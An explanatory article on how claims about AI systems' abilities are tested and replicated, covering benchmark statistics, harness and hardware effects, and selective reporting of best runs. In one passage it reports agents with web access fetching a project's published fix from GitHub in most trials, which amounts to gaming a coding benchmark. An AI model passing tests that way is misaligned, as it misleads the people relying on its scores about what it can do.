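# Replicating and verifying claims about what AI systems can do

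## What does a claim about an AI system's abilities say, and what would replicate it?

A capability claim states that a given AI system can, or cannot, do a given kind of task under stated conditions. Companies make such claims when they release a product, researchers when they publish an experiment, and critics when they find a system failing at an easy task. Other people then try to confirm the claims, with mixed success. The results can affect funding for the whole field. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) reports that in a 1987 speech test run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, the best AI of the day did no better than plain statistical methods, and that this helped cause a long slump in funding. In 2012, a strong result on ImageNet, a test of image classification, helped end the slump.

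Most claims today are about language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to produce more text, and agents, which are language models that use software tools to work through a task in steps. The usual evidence is a score, such as "the model scored 80%".

### What stands behind a score

Suppose a web application's login page admits anyone who leaves the password field empty, and someone gives an AI agent the bug report and asks for a fix. The bug comes from *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a testing guide from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models.

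The model only generates text. The harness around it consists of the prompts, tools, time limits and number of attempts, plus the software that trims the conversation when it grows too long. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring answers, and the grader is the program, model or person that decides whether an answer counts as correct. Two short automated tests could grade a fix for the login bug, one submitting an empty password and the other submitting no password. The fix would pass if the application refused both. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used bug-fixing benchmark, grades fixes with tests in the same way, using 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. A fix passes only if the failing tests now succeed and nothing that worked before has broken.

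"The model scored 80%" is shorthand for saying that a specific model, run in a specific harness, passed a specific grader on 80% of a specific set of tasks. Changing the model, harness, tasks or grader can change the score.

How much the harness changes a score is disputed. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) collects cases where the effect was large. On SWE-bench Pro, a related benchmark, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in a standard harness and 55.4% in Anthropic's Claude Code. The scores of six leading models in the standard harness spanned only 4.9 points, so here the harness mattered more than the choice of model.

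Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, are more sceptical, because most such comparisons run each harness only once, and scores from ten runs of the same setup can vary by up to 6 points. They tested seven models in three production harnesses and also repeated runs with nothing changed. No harness led consistently. On their larger set of 445 tasks, eight of the twelve pairwise differences between harnesses were within 5 points. But one harness, OpenCode, scored 8 to 9 points below both others with one model and 14 points above one of them with another model. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Fail*, tested four models in each of four harnesses and also found that the ranking of harnesses changed with the model.

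These findings conflict less than they seem to. Mature harnesses mostly give similar scores when they are connected to the benchmark with equal care, but a poor connection can lower a score substantially. Liu and Han cite a harness whose score rose from 19.1% to 73.4% after its testers replaced a bare-bones connection to the benchmark with a complete one. In both cases the score reflects the model and the harness together, and nobody can tell from a single score how much the model contributed.

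The other components are also less fixed than they sound. Several companies may serve the same open model, and Epoch AI, a research group that runs benchmarks independently, found that scores differed between providers for every open model it tried. At one provider, the reasoning effort setting was never passed to the model, so "low" and "high" gave the same performance. The task set may be incomplete. OpenAI ran 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems for two of its models because of infrastructure trouble. A task set can also become outdated through contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data, which is why OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) recommends a different benchmark. Graders can also be flawed. Anthropic describes a problem found in an audit of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line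 work. If a task asks for a script without saying where to put it, and the tests look in one particular place, a competent agent can fail.

Even if all four are in order, the score covers only the tasks in the benchmark, while most readers want to know about something broader, such as skill at programming. A test has construct validity if it measures the ability that people take it to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark as a task and a metric that together stand for a "phenomenon". In GSM8K, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is a set of grade-school word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the right answer. For the paper, 29 experts reviewed 445 articles that introduced language-model benchmarks. Only 53.4% of the articles offered evidence of construct validity, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates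 or statistical tests to compare results.

*Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) argues that validity belongs to the conclusion someone draws from a test, not to the test alone. The same SWE-bench result can be decent evidence that an agent repairs Python libraries with good test suites but poor evidence that it could replace an engineer. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) gives policymakers a short version of the method, which is to ask what someone is claiming, what they tested, and what evidence connects the two.

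### Seven kinds of claim

"It can fix bugs" might mean any of the following, and the evidence that would sink one of them may leave another untouched.

| Claim | Applied to the login bug | What would refute it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It did this once | The agent fixed the bug last Tuesday | The patched page still accepts an empty password, or a person wrote the patch |
| It does this reliably | The agent fixes nine in ten bugs of this sort | Fresh attempts with clearly more failures than that |
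| It beats another system, or people | It fixes more of them than a rival agent or a staff engineer | A comparison on the same bugs and equal terms, in which the lead disappears |
| This method caused the gain | It fixes more bugs because its makers gave it a memory | The same agent does as well without the memory |
| It helps people work | Engineers close bug reports sooner with it | Engineers without it close comparable reports just as fast |
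| It found something new | Nobody knew about the hole until the agent found it | An older report of the same hole |
| It cannot do this | The agent cannot repair a login system | A genuine success under the stated conditions |

A claim that an AI system succeeded once needs the least evidence. If an agent is said to have fixed a login page that accepted empty passwords, someone can try an empty password on the patched page and read the log to see whether the agent made the fix. The claim remains true even if the agent fails at the same task the next day.

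An agent's reported success rate depends on how repeated attempts are scored, and some scoring can make the agent look more reliable than it is. Suppose an agent succeeds with probability p on each attempt, and that attempts are independent. The chance of at least one success in k attempts, called pass@k, is 1 − (1 − p)^k. The chance that all k succeed, called pass^k, is p^k. With p = 0.75 and three attempts, pass@k is about 98% and pass^k is about 42%. Pass@k matters to a buyer who can test every patch and keep the one that works, while pass^k is more useful to a buyer who plans to install patches without reading them.

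Comparisons go wrong when the two sides had different help. Rogers and Luccioni (2024), in *Position*, complained that claims to be "state of the art" mixed general models that were given a handful of examples with models trained on the task itself. On SuperGLUE, a benchmark of language understanding, GPT-3 with a few examples averaged 71.8, while the older RoBERTa, trained for the tasks, reached 84.6. The same problem arises in comparisons with people, because an engineer who wrote the login page is a different baseline from one who has never seen it.

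To credit a method with a gain, one needs a control condition, a version of the experiment that differs only in the factor under study. *Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) kept the model and 169 SWE-bench tasks fixed and changed how the harness handled a very short working memory. The new harness shortened old tool results and intervened when the agent repeated itself or stalled. Complete solutions rose from 43 to 72, and the same changes helped three other models. This is good evidence that the two changes together help when working memory is very short, but it doesn't show how much each contributed.

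Unlike the other claims, a claim that an agent helps people is about the engineers who use it. An agent may fix the login bug in four minutes but save nobody any time if checking the patch takes an hour. Testing the claim requires a baseline, the result without the thing being tested, which here means engineers working without the agent. Novelty depends on what other people already know, so rerunning the agent can't settle it. Somebody has to search the old bug reports, and finding nothing is weaker evidence than finding a match.

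Of the seven claims, "it cannot" is the hardest to support and, read strictly, the easiest to refute. A system with success rate p fails K times in a row with probability (1 − p)^K. Setting that to 5% gives p of roughly 3/K, the upper bound that *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) uses. After 128 straight failures, the true rate could still be as high as 2.3%. At a rate of 2%, a thousand attempts would produce about twenty successes on average. The paper therefore separates tasks with a negligible success rate from tasks where the rate is high enough to rule out lucky guesses. A critic who says "cannot" should likewise say whether an occasional lucky guess would count against the claim.

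A model may also fail a task for reasons other than a lack of ability. Anthropic warns that when the strongest models never pass a task over many trials, the task is most often broken. Or the tester may have put too little into elicitation, the effort to get a model's best performance. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) repeats a definition from philosophy, under which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". A system can meet that definition and still do poorly on one prompt. When users suspected that GPT-4 was getting worse, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) found that its behaviour had changed but found no evidence that it had lost ability. Users needed slightly different prompts to get the old results.

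### Four ways to check

Reproduction means running the original test again with the same model, data and code, such as the same agent on the same 500 bugs with the same settings. Replication means testing the same claim with a new run, new data or a new team, for instance when another laboratory collects its own login bugs and tries the agent on those. The distinction is less sharp for language models, because even a faithful rerun generates new answers. A result is robust if it holds under reasonable changes of wording, settings or model. If the agent fixes the bug only when the report contains the word "authentication", the result isn't robust. Verification means checking directly, by any method, that an output or a stated result is correct, for instance by leaving the password field empty and pressing enter to test a login fix.

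Some fields swap the meanings of "reproducibility" and "replicability". The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) uses "reproducibility" for obtaining consistent results from the same data and code and "replicability" for obtaining consistent results from new data, which is close to the usage above. The Association for Computing Machinery, the main society of computer scientists, used the words the other way round until its *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) swapped them. The reversed usage persists elsewhere, as in Timoneda and Vallejo Vera's November 2026 chapter in *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research*, which uses "replicability" for the same data, code and model, and "reproducibility" for the same model on new data. It is safer to go by what the second team held constant than by the label.

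In the same chapter, Timoneda and Vallejo Vera treat each run of a language model as one draw from a distribution. Models rarely give identical output twice, so nearly every replication would fail if it had to match the original output exactly. The original researchers should run their task several times and report the average and the spread. A replication succeeds if its results fall within margins fixed in advance, for instance within two standard deviations of the original average, with similar limits on the spread and on how often the answers to individual items change.

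Suppose an agent averages 80% over ten runs, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. A second team that gets 78% has replicated the result, and one that gets 74% has not. The limit on differences in individual items matters because two runs can have the same total but succeed on different tasks. On the 45 hardest tasks in Liu and Han's study, two runs of an unchanged setup typically had different outcomes on 13% of the tasks.

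A weakness of this standard is that noisy original results are easy to replicate. With a standard deviation of 6 points, any score from 68% to 92% would pass. If the original team ran the test only once, there is no spread between runs to use, only an estimate of the standard error, which is the typical distance between a measured score and the score that unlimited testing would give.

Runs can also agree and still be wrong, as Timoneda and Vallejo Vera stress. If the grader for the login bug checks only the empty password, and the agent's patch lets in anyone who types a single space, every rerun will show the same success, so somebody has to look at the patch to find the error.

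### True, useful, new

Suppose the agent's patch works but matches, line for line, one that a volunteer posted two years ago. One commentator calls the agent a fraud. Another replies that the patch closed the security hole, which is all the company wanted. Both accept that the agent fixed the bug, and they may agree on every other fact too. The first is talking about whether the result is new, and the second about whether it is useful.

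Cases like this are common. In early runs where Liu and Han gave agents access to the web, the agents fetched the project's own published fix from GitHub in 71% of the trials with DeepSeek and Qwen models. That might be sensible for a company with a broken login page, but it makes the runs useless to a researcher who wants to know whether the model can work out a repair, so Liu and Han discarded them.

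An AI system can also pass a test without producing useful work. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, had maintainers of open-source projects review AI-written fixes that pass SWE-bench Verified's tests, and found that the maintainers would reject many of them. A system can also do useful work and fail the test. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking task as written because it found a loophole in the airline's policy and got the customer a better result than the one scored as correct.

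## Why does the same test give different scores?

When a second team runs a published benchmark on the same model, it rarely gets exactly the published score. Part of the gap is due to luck, because a benchmark has a limited number of questions and a model may answer the same question differently each time. The rest is due to settings, such as the memory limit on the machine where an agent works. Using more questions and more runs reduces the effect of luck but not the effect of settings. If the machine has too little memory, the average score over a thousand runs will be precise but still too low.

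### Luck in the questions

A benchmark could have contained other questions of the same kind, and a model would have scored a little higher or lower on those. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions as a random sample from an unlimited supply of similar ones. Miller, who works at Anthropic, took the statistical methods from older experimental sciences, and later papers on the statistics of AI testing regularly build on this work.

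Suppose a model would get a share p of the whole supply right. Each question then scores 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, so the average is p. The variance, which is the average squared distance from that average, is p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p², and this simplifies to p(1 − p). The variances of independent questions add up, so the total over n questions has variance np(1 − p). Dividing the total by n to get a score divides the variance by n², which leaves p(1 − p)/n. The standard error is the square root of that:

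SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

Nobody knows the true p, so testers use the measured score instead. A model that gets 85% on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, a science test, has a standard error of 2.5 points. A model that gets 50% on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, has a standard error of 9 points. The usual 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, so it runs from about 80% to 90% for the science score and from about 32% to 68% for the mathematics score.

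Short tests are still common because good agent tasks take a lot of work to write. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0* lists 66 tasks in the current version of that benchmark. With one attempt per task, a score of 50% would have a standard error of about 6 percentage points, and halving that error would take four times as many tasks.

The formula assumes that the questions are independent, but often they aren't. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misreads a passage may get several questions wrong. Statisticians call such groups of questions clusters. For every pair of questions in the same cluster, Miller's correction multiplies the two scores' deviations from the average score. It then adds up these products, divides by n², and adds the result to the ordinary variance. The products roughly cancel out if the answers within a cluster are unrelated,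 but the standard error grows if they tend to be right or wrong together.

The correction can be large. In tests of Anthropic models, it raised the standard error on DROP from 0.44 to 1.34 points. On MGSM, which repeats 250 arithmetic problems in several languages, the increase was from 0.86 to 1.62 points, so the benchmark's 2,500 questions carry about as much information as 700 independent ones. On RACE-H, another reading test, the increase was only about 10%. Many testers still leave out such corrections. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a 2026 finding by Messing that standard errors from typical testing software are 40 to 60% too small.

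### Luck in the answers

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. It normally picks each token at random, favouring the more probable ones, so it may solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next.

Miller splits the variance of a score into a part from the choice of questions and a part from the randomness of the answers. Having the model answer each question several times shrinks only the second part. In Miller's example, the model's chance of answering a question correctly is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The variance per question is then 1/12 from the questions and 1/6 from the answers. Compared with one answer per question, two answers cut the total variance by a third, four cut it by half, and no number can cut it by more than two thirds.

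On 198 such questions, the standard error is 3.6 points with one answer each and 2.2 points with ten. If somebody cares only about those 198 questions, perhaps because they are the actual forms an office has to process, the choice of questions adds no error, and the standard error with ten answers each is 0.9 points.

NIST, the US standards agency, built its 2026 guidance around this difference. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) separates "benchmark accuracy", which concerns the questions in the test, from "generalized accuracy", which concerns the wider supply of similar questions. It recommends statistical models that estimate how difficult each question is and how much each source contributes to the variance. Future Ethics, an AI lab that endorses the guidance, points out that a buyer needs to know whether a score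 generalises. The choice between the two kinds of accuracy also affects the error bars, so two testers with identical data can honestly report different ones. NIST's companion document on running automated benchmarks was still a draft open for comment in early 2026, and NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge".

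Most models have a temperature setting that turns off randomness at zero, so that the model always takes the most probable token. Miller advises against using it to reduce noise. In a true/false version of the example above, the model at temperature zero always succeeds on questions where it had a better than even chance, and always fails on the others. The variance between questions triples, from 1/12 to 1/4, and repeated answers can no longer reduce it. The expected score can also change. If the chances of success range from one third to 1, it rises from 67% to 75%, although the model hasn't improved.

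A model can give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature zero. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Thinking Machines gave a large Qwen model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were the same for the first 102 tokens, up to the words "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

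The cause is rounding. A computer keeps only a limited number of digits, so the order in which it adds numbers can affect the result. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is rounded away. Subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. In a language model, such errors are usually tiny, but they can change which token the model picks when two are almost equally probable. Once one token differs, the rest of the answer can differ too.

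Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* by running four small models at temperature zero on 12 hardware set-ups. The set-ups combined two types of graphics processor (GPU), two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes (the number of requests processed together). With BF16, a common 16-bit number format, a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model's score on the 30 AIME problems had a standard deviation of 9.15 points across the set-ups. The spread would be about the same if a coin toss decided whether each answer was right. On the 500 problems of MATH500, the standard deviation was about 1 point. Models that don't write out long reasoning varied less, by under 2 points on AIME, presumably because shorter answers have fewer chances to diverge.

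Yuan and colleagues attributed the changes in the order of addition to parallel threads. Thinking Machines disagrees, because a GPU that repeats the same matrix multiplication gets exactly the same result every time, despite its many threads. The order changes with the batch size, which depends on how many other people are using the service. This explanation fits the measurements of Yuan and colleagues, who varied the batch size themselves, but it suggests a different remedy.

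Thinking Machines rewrote the calculations so that the order of addition no longer depends on the batch, and all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test, the modified software took 42 seconds for a job that normally took 26. Yuan and colleagues instead calculate with 32-bit numbers, which nearly eliminates the variation on AIME but doubles memory use and running time. They also offer a version that stores the model in 16 bits and needs a third less memory than full 32-bit calculation. The Thinking Machines method is enough for a laboratory that wants to repeat its own runs exactly, but it doesn't guarantee the same result on another type of GPU. 32-bit calculation is therefore the better choice for an outside team with different machines.

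Most testers can run the test many times with random sampling and report the average score. When Yuan and colleagues averaged 16 runs on AIME, a reasoning model's score still varied by 1.7 points between set-ups. Averaging 64 runs reduced the variation to 0.4 points.

### Time, memory and the company running the model

The computer running a test affects agents' scores more than chatbots', because agents install software and run programs during the test. Anthropic noticed this when its scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 didn't match the official leaderboard. Its computers stopped any task as soon as it exceeded the stated memory, while the leaderboard's computers allowed brief excesses. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports a comparison of six resource levels with the same model, harness and tasks. The score rose by 6 points from the tightest level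 to no limit.

Giving the agents up to about three times the stated resources mostly prevented crashes, which fell from 5.8% to 2.1% of attempts. The score hardly changed, since most of the agents that crashed had been heading for a wrong solution anyway. Beyond that level, crashes fell by only another 1.6 points, but the score rose by almost 4 because the agents had begun to solve tasks in ways that need a lot of memory. In one task, which involves fitting a statistical model, some AI models start by installing a large set of data-science packages. Under tight limits, the machine runs out of memory before they write any code, but AI models that program the mathematics from scratch succeed.

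Neither level of resource limits is simply the correct one, because tight limits favour agents that use few resources and generous limits favour agents that make good use of heavy tools. The effect also depends on the benchmark. On 227 SWE-bench problems with ten attempts each, five times the memory added only 1.54 points. Anthropic tested this rigorously only on its own models. It advises distrusting leads of less than 3 points on agent leaderboards unless the settings are known to match, which seems sensible because ordinary sampling error adds further uncertainty.

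Time affects scores in a similar way. Anthropic saw scores vary with the time of day, probably because its servers respond more slowly when they are busy, though it didn't measure this formally. Terminal-Bench has since used Anthropic's method to choose new limits, and version 4.0 gives every task eight hours. The strongest models now rarely run out of time, but Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes still did. It used 21.6 billion tokens on its leaderboard run, compared with 6.5 billion for Claude Opus 5.

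The benchmark's maintainers also changed what its version numbers mean. A change in the first number means that the tasks or resources have changed, so users should run the test again. A change in the second means that only the grading has changed, so they can regrade their old runs. A change in the third means that old scores are still valid. This is useful because repairs to a benchmark can move scores a lot. Buchanan, Linderman and Re, in *Benchmarks as Software* (2026), found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. After they fixed the defects, the scores of 19 agents rose by up to 12 points, while the ranking stayed almost the same. Someone who compared an old score with a new one could have mistaken the effect of the repairs for an improvement in the agents.

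For open models, the score can also depend on which company runs the model. Epoch AI found that scores differed between providers, and there are at least two possible explanations. Providers use different GPUs and batch sizes, which should cause differences that mostly average out over many runs. A provider might also never pass the reasoning setting to the model, an error that averaging won't remove. A tester can distinguish between the two by running the same questions several times at each provider and checking whether the gap persists.

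### Comparing two systems

Most people look at scores to find out which system is better. For that purpose, the standard error of each score is the wrong number to use if both systems took the same test, because both faced the same easy and hard tasks. Suppose agents A and B each attempt 500 tasks, with these results:

| | B solves it | B fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A solves it | 370 | 40 |
| A fails | 25 | 65 |

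A scores 82% and B scores 79%, a gap of 3 points. A paired comparison uses the difference on each task, which is +1 where only A succeeds, −1 where only B succeeds and 0 otherwise. The average difference is 15/500, or 0.03. The average squared difference is 65/500, or 0.13, so the variance is 0.13 − 0.03², or about 0.129. Dividing by 500 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 1.6 points.

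Someone with only the two totals would have to combine their separate standard errors, which gives about 2.5 points. That figure is too large because it allows for A getting easier tasks than B by chance, when both had the same tasks. Miller therefore calls the paired method a "free" reduction in variance. However, it requires results for every task, and many companies publish only totals.

Even the paired comparison doesn't settle the matter. The 95% confidence interval runs from just below zero to about 6 points, so A is probably better but the evidence falls short of the usual standard. A larger test would help. The number of tasks needed is

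n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × variance / gap²

where 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of a false alarm, and 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a gap that really exists. Statisticians call that chance the power of a test. With a variance of 0.129 and a gap of 0.03, the answer is about 1,100 tasks. With 500 tasks, a test would miss a true gap of this size more than half the time. With the 66 tasks of Terminal-Bench 4.0 and one attempt at each, two agents that disagree about as often as A and B would have to be roughly 12 points apart.

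Attempting each task several times can partly make up for having few tasks. Miller calculates that, under plausible assumptions, collecting ten answers per question instead of one on a 198-question test reduces the smallest detectable gap in scores from 13.2 to 7.5 points. Reducing it much further requires more questions.

None of these methods is advanced, and *evalci* (2026), which introduces free software for clustered and paired comparisons, notes that every method it includes is decades old. Another precaution that takes little effort is to compare two samples from the same model, as *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* does. The true difference is zero, so a significant result means something is wrong with the analysis or the set-up. Liu and Han found that an unchanged agent's scores differed by several points, so a new agent's three-point lead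 could be due to chance.

### Right once and right every time

An average score can also hide how often a system fails at something it can do. If a model answers correctly 99% of the time, and its errors are independent, the chance of 100 correct answers in a row is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. To have a 99% chance of answering all 100 correctly, it would need to be right 99.99% of the time. A benchmark of a few hundred questions can't confirm a rate that high, because a model that is right only 99.9% of the time still has a 74% chance of answering 300 questions without an error.

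*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues), published by Google DeepMind on November 24, 2026, tests this kind of reliability with 544 prompts that most people would find easy. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The prompts come in families of four close variants. The strictest score, "family pass^4", gives credit only if a model gets all four variants right on each of four attempts, or 16 correct answers.

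The best five of the 18 models got 96 to 98% of single answers right. On the strictest score, they averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. According to Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first. All five could solve every family when one success in four attempts was enough, so they didn't lack the ability altogether. Among all 18 models, the gap between the lenient and strict scores ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 points.

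The top models got all 16 answers right in more families than their single-answer scores would suggest. If a model were right 97% of the time and its errors fell at random, it would get 16 out of 16 in only 61% of families. Instead, each model answers perfectly in most families and makes repeated errors in a few. Most of those few involve pictures, as visual perception accounts for 73% of the wrong answers. Concentrated errors are better for users than random ones, because users can learn which kinds of task to check. The simple calculation with 0.99¹⁰⁰ can therefore be too pessimistic for a varied set of tasks.

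Kelly and colleagues kept a starting prompt only if at least one of five earlier models got it wrong in four attempts, and they looked for failures that people would find absurd. The results therefore don't show how often models fail at easy questions in general, and a random sample of such questions would presumably produce fewer errors. The 544 prompts also form only 136 families, so a strict score of 86% has a standard error of about 3 points, and small differences in rank near the top mean little.

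### The best of many runs

Random variation between runs biases published scores when somebody can choose which result to publish. If an agent averages 80% with a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points between runs, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 standard deviations above the average, so a company that reports only that run will report about 82.3%. The claim can be misleading even if every number in the report is accurate. A second team that runs the agent once will probably get a lower score, and may wrongly suspect a fault in its own set-up.

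The best-known case concerns Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two anonymous answers to their prompt and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into a ranking that has greatly influenced the industry and the press. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers. They found that a few companies could test many versions of a model privately and publish only the score they liked best. Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4. In simulations, choosing the best of ten versions raised the score by about 100 points. A 100-point lead corresponds to winning 64% of contests.

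Some of that gain can be real. If the versions differ in quality, picking the best one is ordinary product development, and users benefit if the company releases it. But Singh and colleagues note that the model on the leaderboard was not guaranteed to be the one the public could use. They also found that the large companies received far more of the Arena's data. Google and OpenAI each got about a fifth, while 83 models with downloadable weights shared 29.7%. In their experiment, adding Arena data to a model's training raised its win rate on a related test from 23.5% to 49.9%.

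Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they say they began the study because they suspected the site was showing their own model too rarely. They asked the Arena to make every score permanent and to limit private testing, for instance to three versions at a time. LMArena, which runs the site, rejected the accusation of unfairness. It said that a company isn't treated unfairly when a competitor chooses to submit more models, and that publishing scores for models nobody can use made no sense.

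The reply partly answers the complaint about fairness, at least if every company knew it could do the same. It doesn't address the statistical problem. Even if every company tested 27 versions, each published score would still be the highest of 27 and therefore, on average, too high. New votes after the release can correct this if they are for the same model and the site doesn't mix them with the lucky early ones. On a benchmark with fixed questions, the company would have to test the chosen version again on new questions.

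Hidden selection inflates a score less when the versions are more similar. Suppose 27 equally good versions take a 198-question test on which each has a standard error of 2.5 points. If their errors were independent, the best would score about 5 points too high. But versions of the same model tend to get the same questions wrong, which reduces the excess. The excess is about 1.6 points if the correlation between their scores is 0.9, and about 3.7 points if the correlation is 0.46.

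Both correlations come from *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026), which measured them in one family of small Qwen models. The higher figure comes from pooling all the questions, and the lower one from giving each benchmark equal weight, as the Open LLM Leaderboard does. In an equally weighted score, the smallest benchmark contributes most of the noise. GSM8K supplied 8.6% of the questions but about 91% of the variance. Outsiders can't measure the correlation for a company's unpublished models and usually don't know how many there were, so Yang and Chen calculate, for each assumed correlation, how many hidden versions there could be before a published lead would no longer hold.

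On the Open LLM Leaderboard, 391 of the 394 leads that one model held over the next were too small to count as evidence, even if nobody had selected the best of several versions. Small leads are to be expected between neighbours in a ranking of almost 400 models, and models far apart in the list may well differ. Among the few leads that were large enough, one on the first version of the leaderboard would no longer count as evidence if the company had tried just three versions of its model. Another, on the second version of the leaderboard, still counted after every adjustment that Yang and Chen applied.

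## Do published scores hold up when outsiders run the tests?

Epoch AI checked eight published scores on GPQA Diamond, the 198-question science test, and got similar results. If AI companies regularly published only their luckiest runs, Epoch AI's scores would have tended to be lower. On some other tests, outsiders have got much lower scores than the company announced, but they had usually tested a different version of the model, given it less computing power or run it in another harness.

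### Eight scores on a science test

For each of eight developers, Epoch AI chose the best-performing model that it had also tested itself. It then compared the published score with its own:

| Model | Developer | Published score (%) | Epoch AI's score (%) | Standard error (points) | z |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 85.7 | 84.5 | 2.2 | 0.55 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Anthropic | 74.9 | 73.2 | 3.2 | 0.53 |
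| DeepSeek R1 | DeepSeek | 71.5 | 71.7 | 3.2 | −0.06 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta | 69.8 | 67.0 | 2.8 | 1.00 |
| Grok 4 | xAI | 87.5 | 87.0 | 2.0 | 0.25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 86.4 | 84.8 | 2.6 | 0.62 |
| Qwen 3 | Alibaba | 71.1 | 70.7 | 2.7 | 0.15 |
| Mistral Large 2407 | Mistral | 48.6 | 51.3 | 2.7 | −1.00 |

The last column, z, is the gap divided by the standard error. For GPT-5, that is (85.7 − 84.5) / 2.2, or 0.55. If the two scores differed only by chance, a gap at least this large would occur about 59% of the time, so it is not evidence that the published score was exaggerated. None of the eight z values is close to the usual threshold of 1.96 in either direction.

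However, this test can only detect large gaps. Multiplying the standard errors by 1.96 gives thresholds of about 4 points for Grok 4 and 6 points for Claude Opus 4.1. A company that gained three points by publishing the best of several runs would have passed, so finding no difference is weak evidence that the scores are equal.

The eight published scores are on average 0.7 points higher than Epoch's, with a standard error of about 1 point if the errors are independent. That is compatible with no inflation or with an average inflation of 2 points. Mistral hadn't published a GPQA score, so Epoch used one from an outside tester that Mistral endorsed. The other seven published scores are on average 1.1 points higher than Epoch's, and six of the seven are higher. Seven coin tosses would give at least six heads one time in 16, so this is at most a hint of a slight upward bias.

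A paired comparison would be more sensitive because both sides used the same 198 questions, but it would need the developers' results for each question. Even the totals suggest that luck in the choice of questions mostly cancelled out, because none of the eight gaps exceeds one standard error, when about a third should otherwise do so.

GPQA Diamond is also one of the easiest tests to repeat. The questions are multiple-choice and need no tools, so the harness can be simple. Developers also know that others will check their scores, because it is one of the few tests that most of them use. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, examined 139 model releases by 11 developers in 2025. The announcements highlighted 231 benchmarks, of which 63.2% appeared in only one developer's announcements and 38.5% in only one release. Epoch's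 result is encouraging about scores on a popular, simple test, but it is weak evidence about scores on other benchmarks.

### When the released model differs from the tested one

In December 2024, OpenAI announced that o3, a model that reasons at length before answering, had solved over 25% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI. The next-best model had solved 2%. After OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, Epoch tested it and measured a score of about 10%. The gap between the two o3 scores is around four times its standard error, so chance is very unlikely to explain it.

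Both the model and the amount of computation had changed. Maity's *OpenAI's o3 model scores lower than initially promised* quotes OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, who said the company got over 25% "in aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning that o3 used an unusually large amount of computation on each problem. Wenda Zhou, another OpenAI employee, said the company had since optimised the model for speed and everyday use. GizmoTechGuru's *Behind the Numbers* (2025) reproduces a statement in which Epoch suggested that OpenAI may also have used a better harness, and may have tested o3 on an older set of 180 problems, whereas Epoch used 290.

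Nobody outside OpenAI can say how much each change contributed, because nobody else ran the December model with the April settings. However, according to a news report in BusinessGhana, OpenAI's December results also included a lower score for o3 that matched Epoch's. If that score came from a run with less computation, the computing budget accounts for most of the gap. In that case, OpenAI's announcement was accurate, but customers who remembered only the 25% would have expected too much of the product.

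Epoch also failed to match OpenAI's FrontierMath score for a smaller model, o3-mini. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* quotes Epoch as saying that it lacked full insight into OpenAI's methods. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that an audit found errors in 42% of FrontierMath's problems, and that scores on the corrected version are consistently higher. Both o3 percentages therefore probably understate what the model could do.

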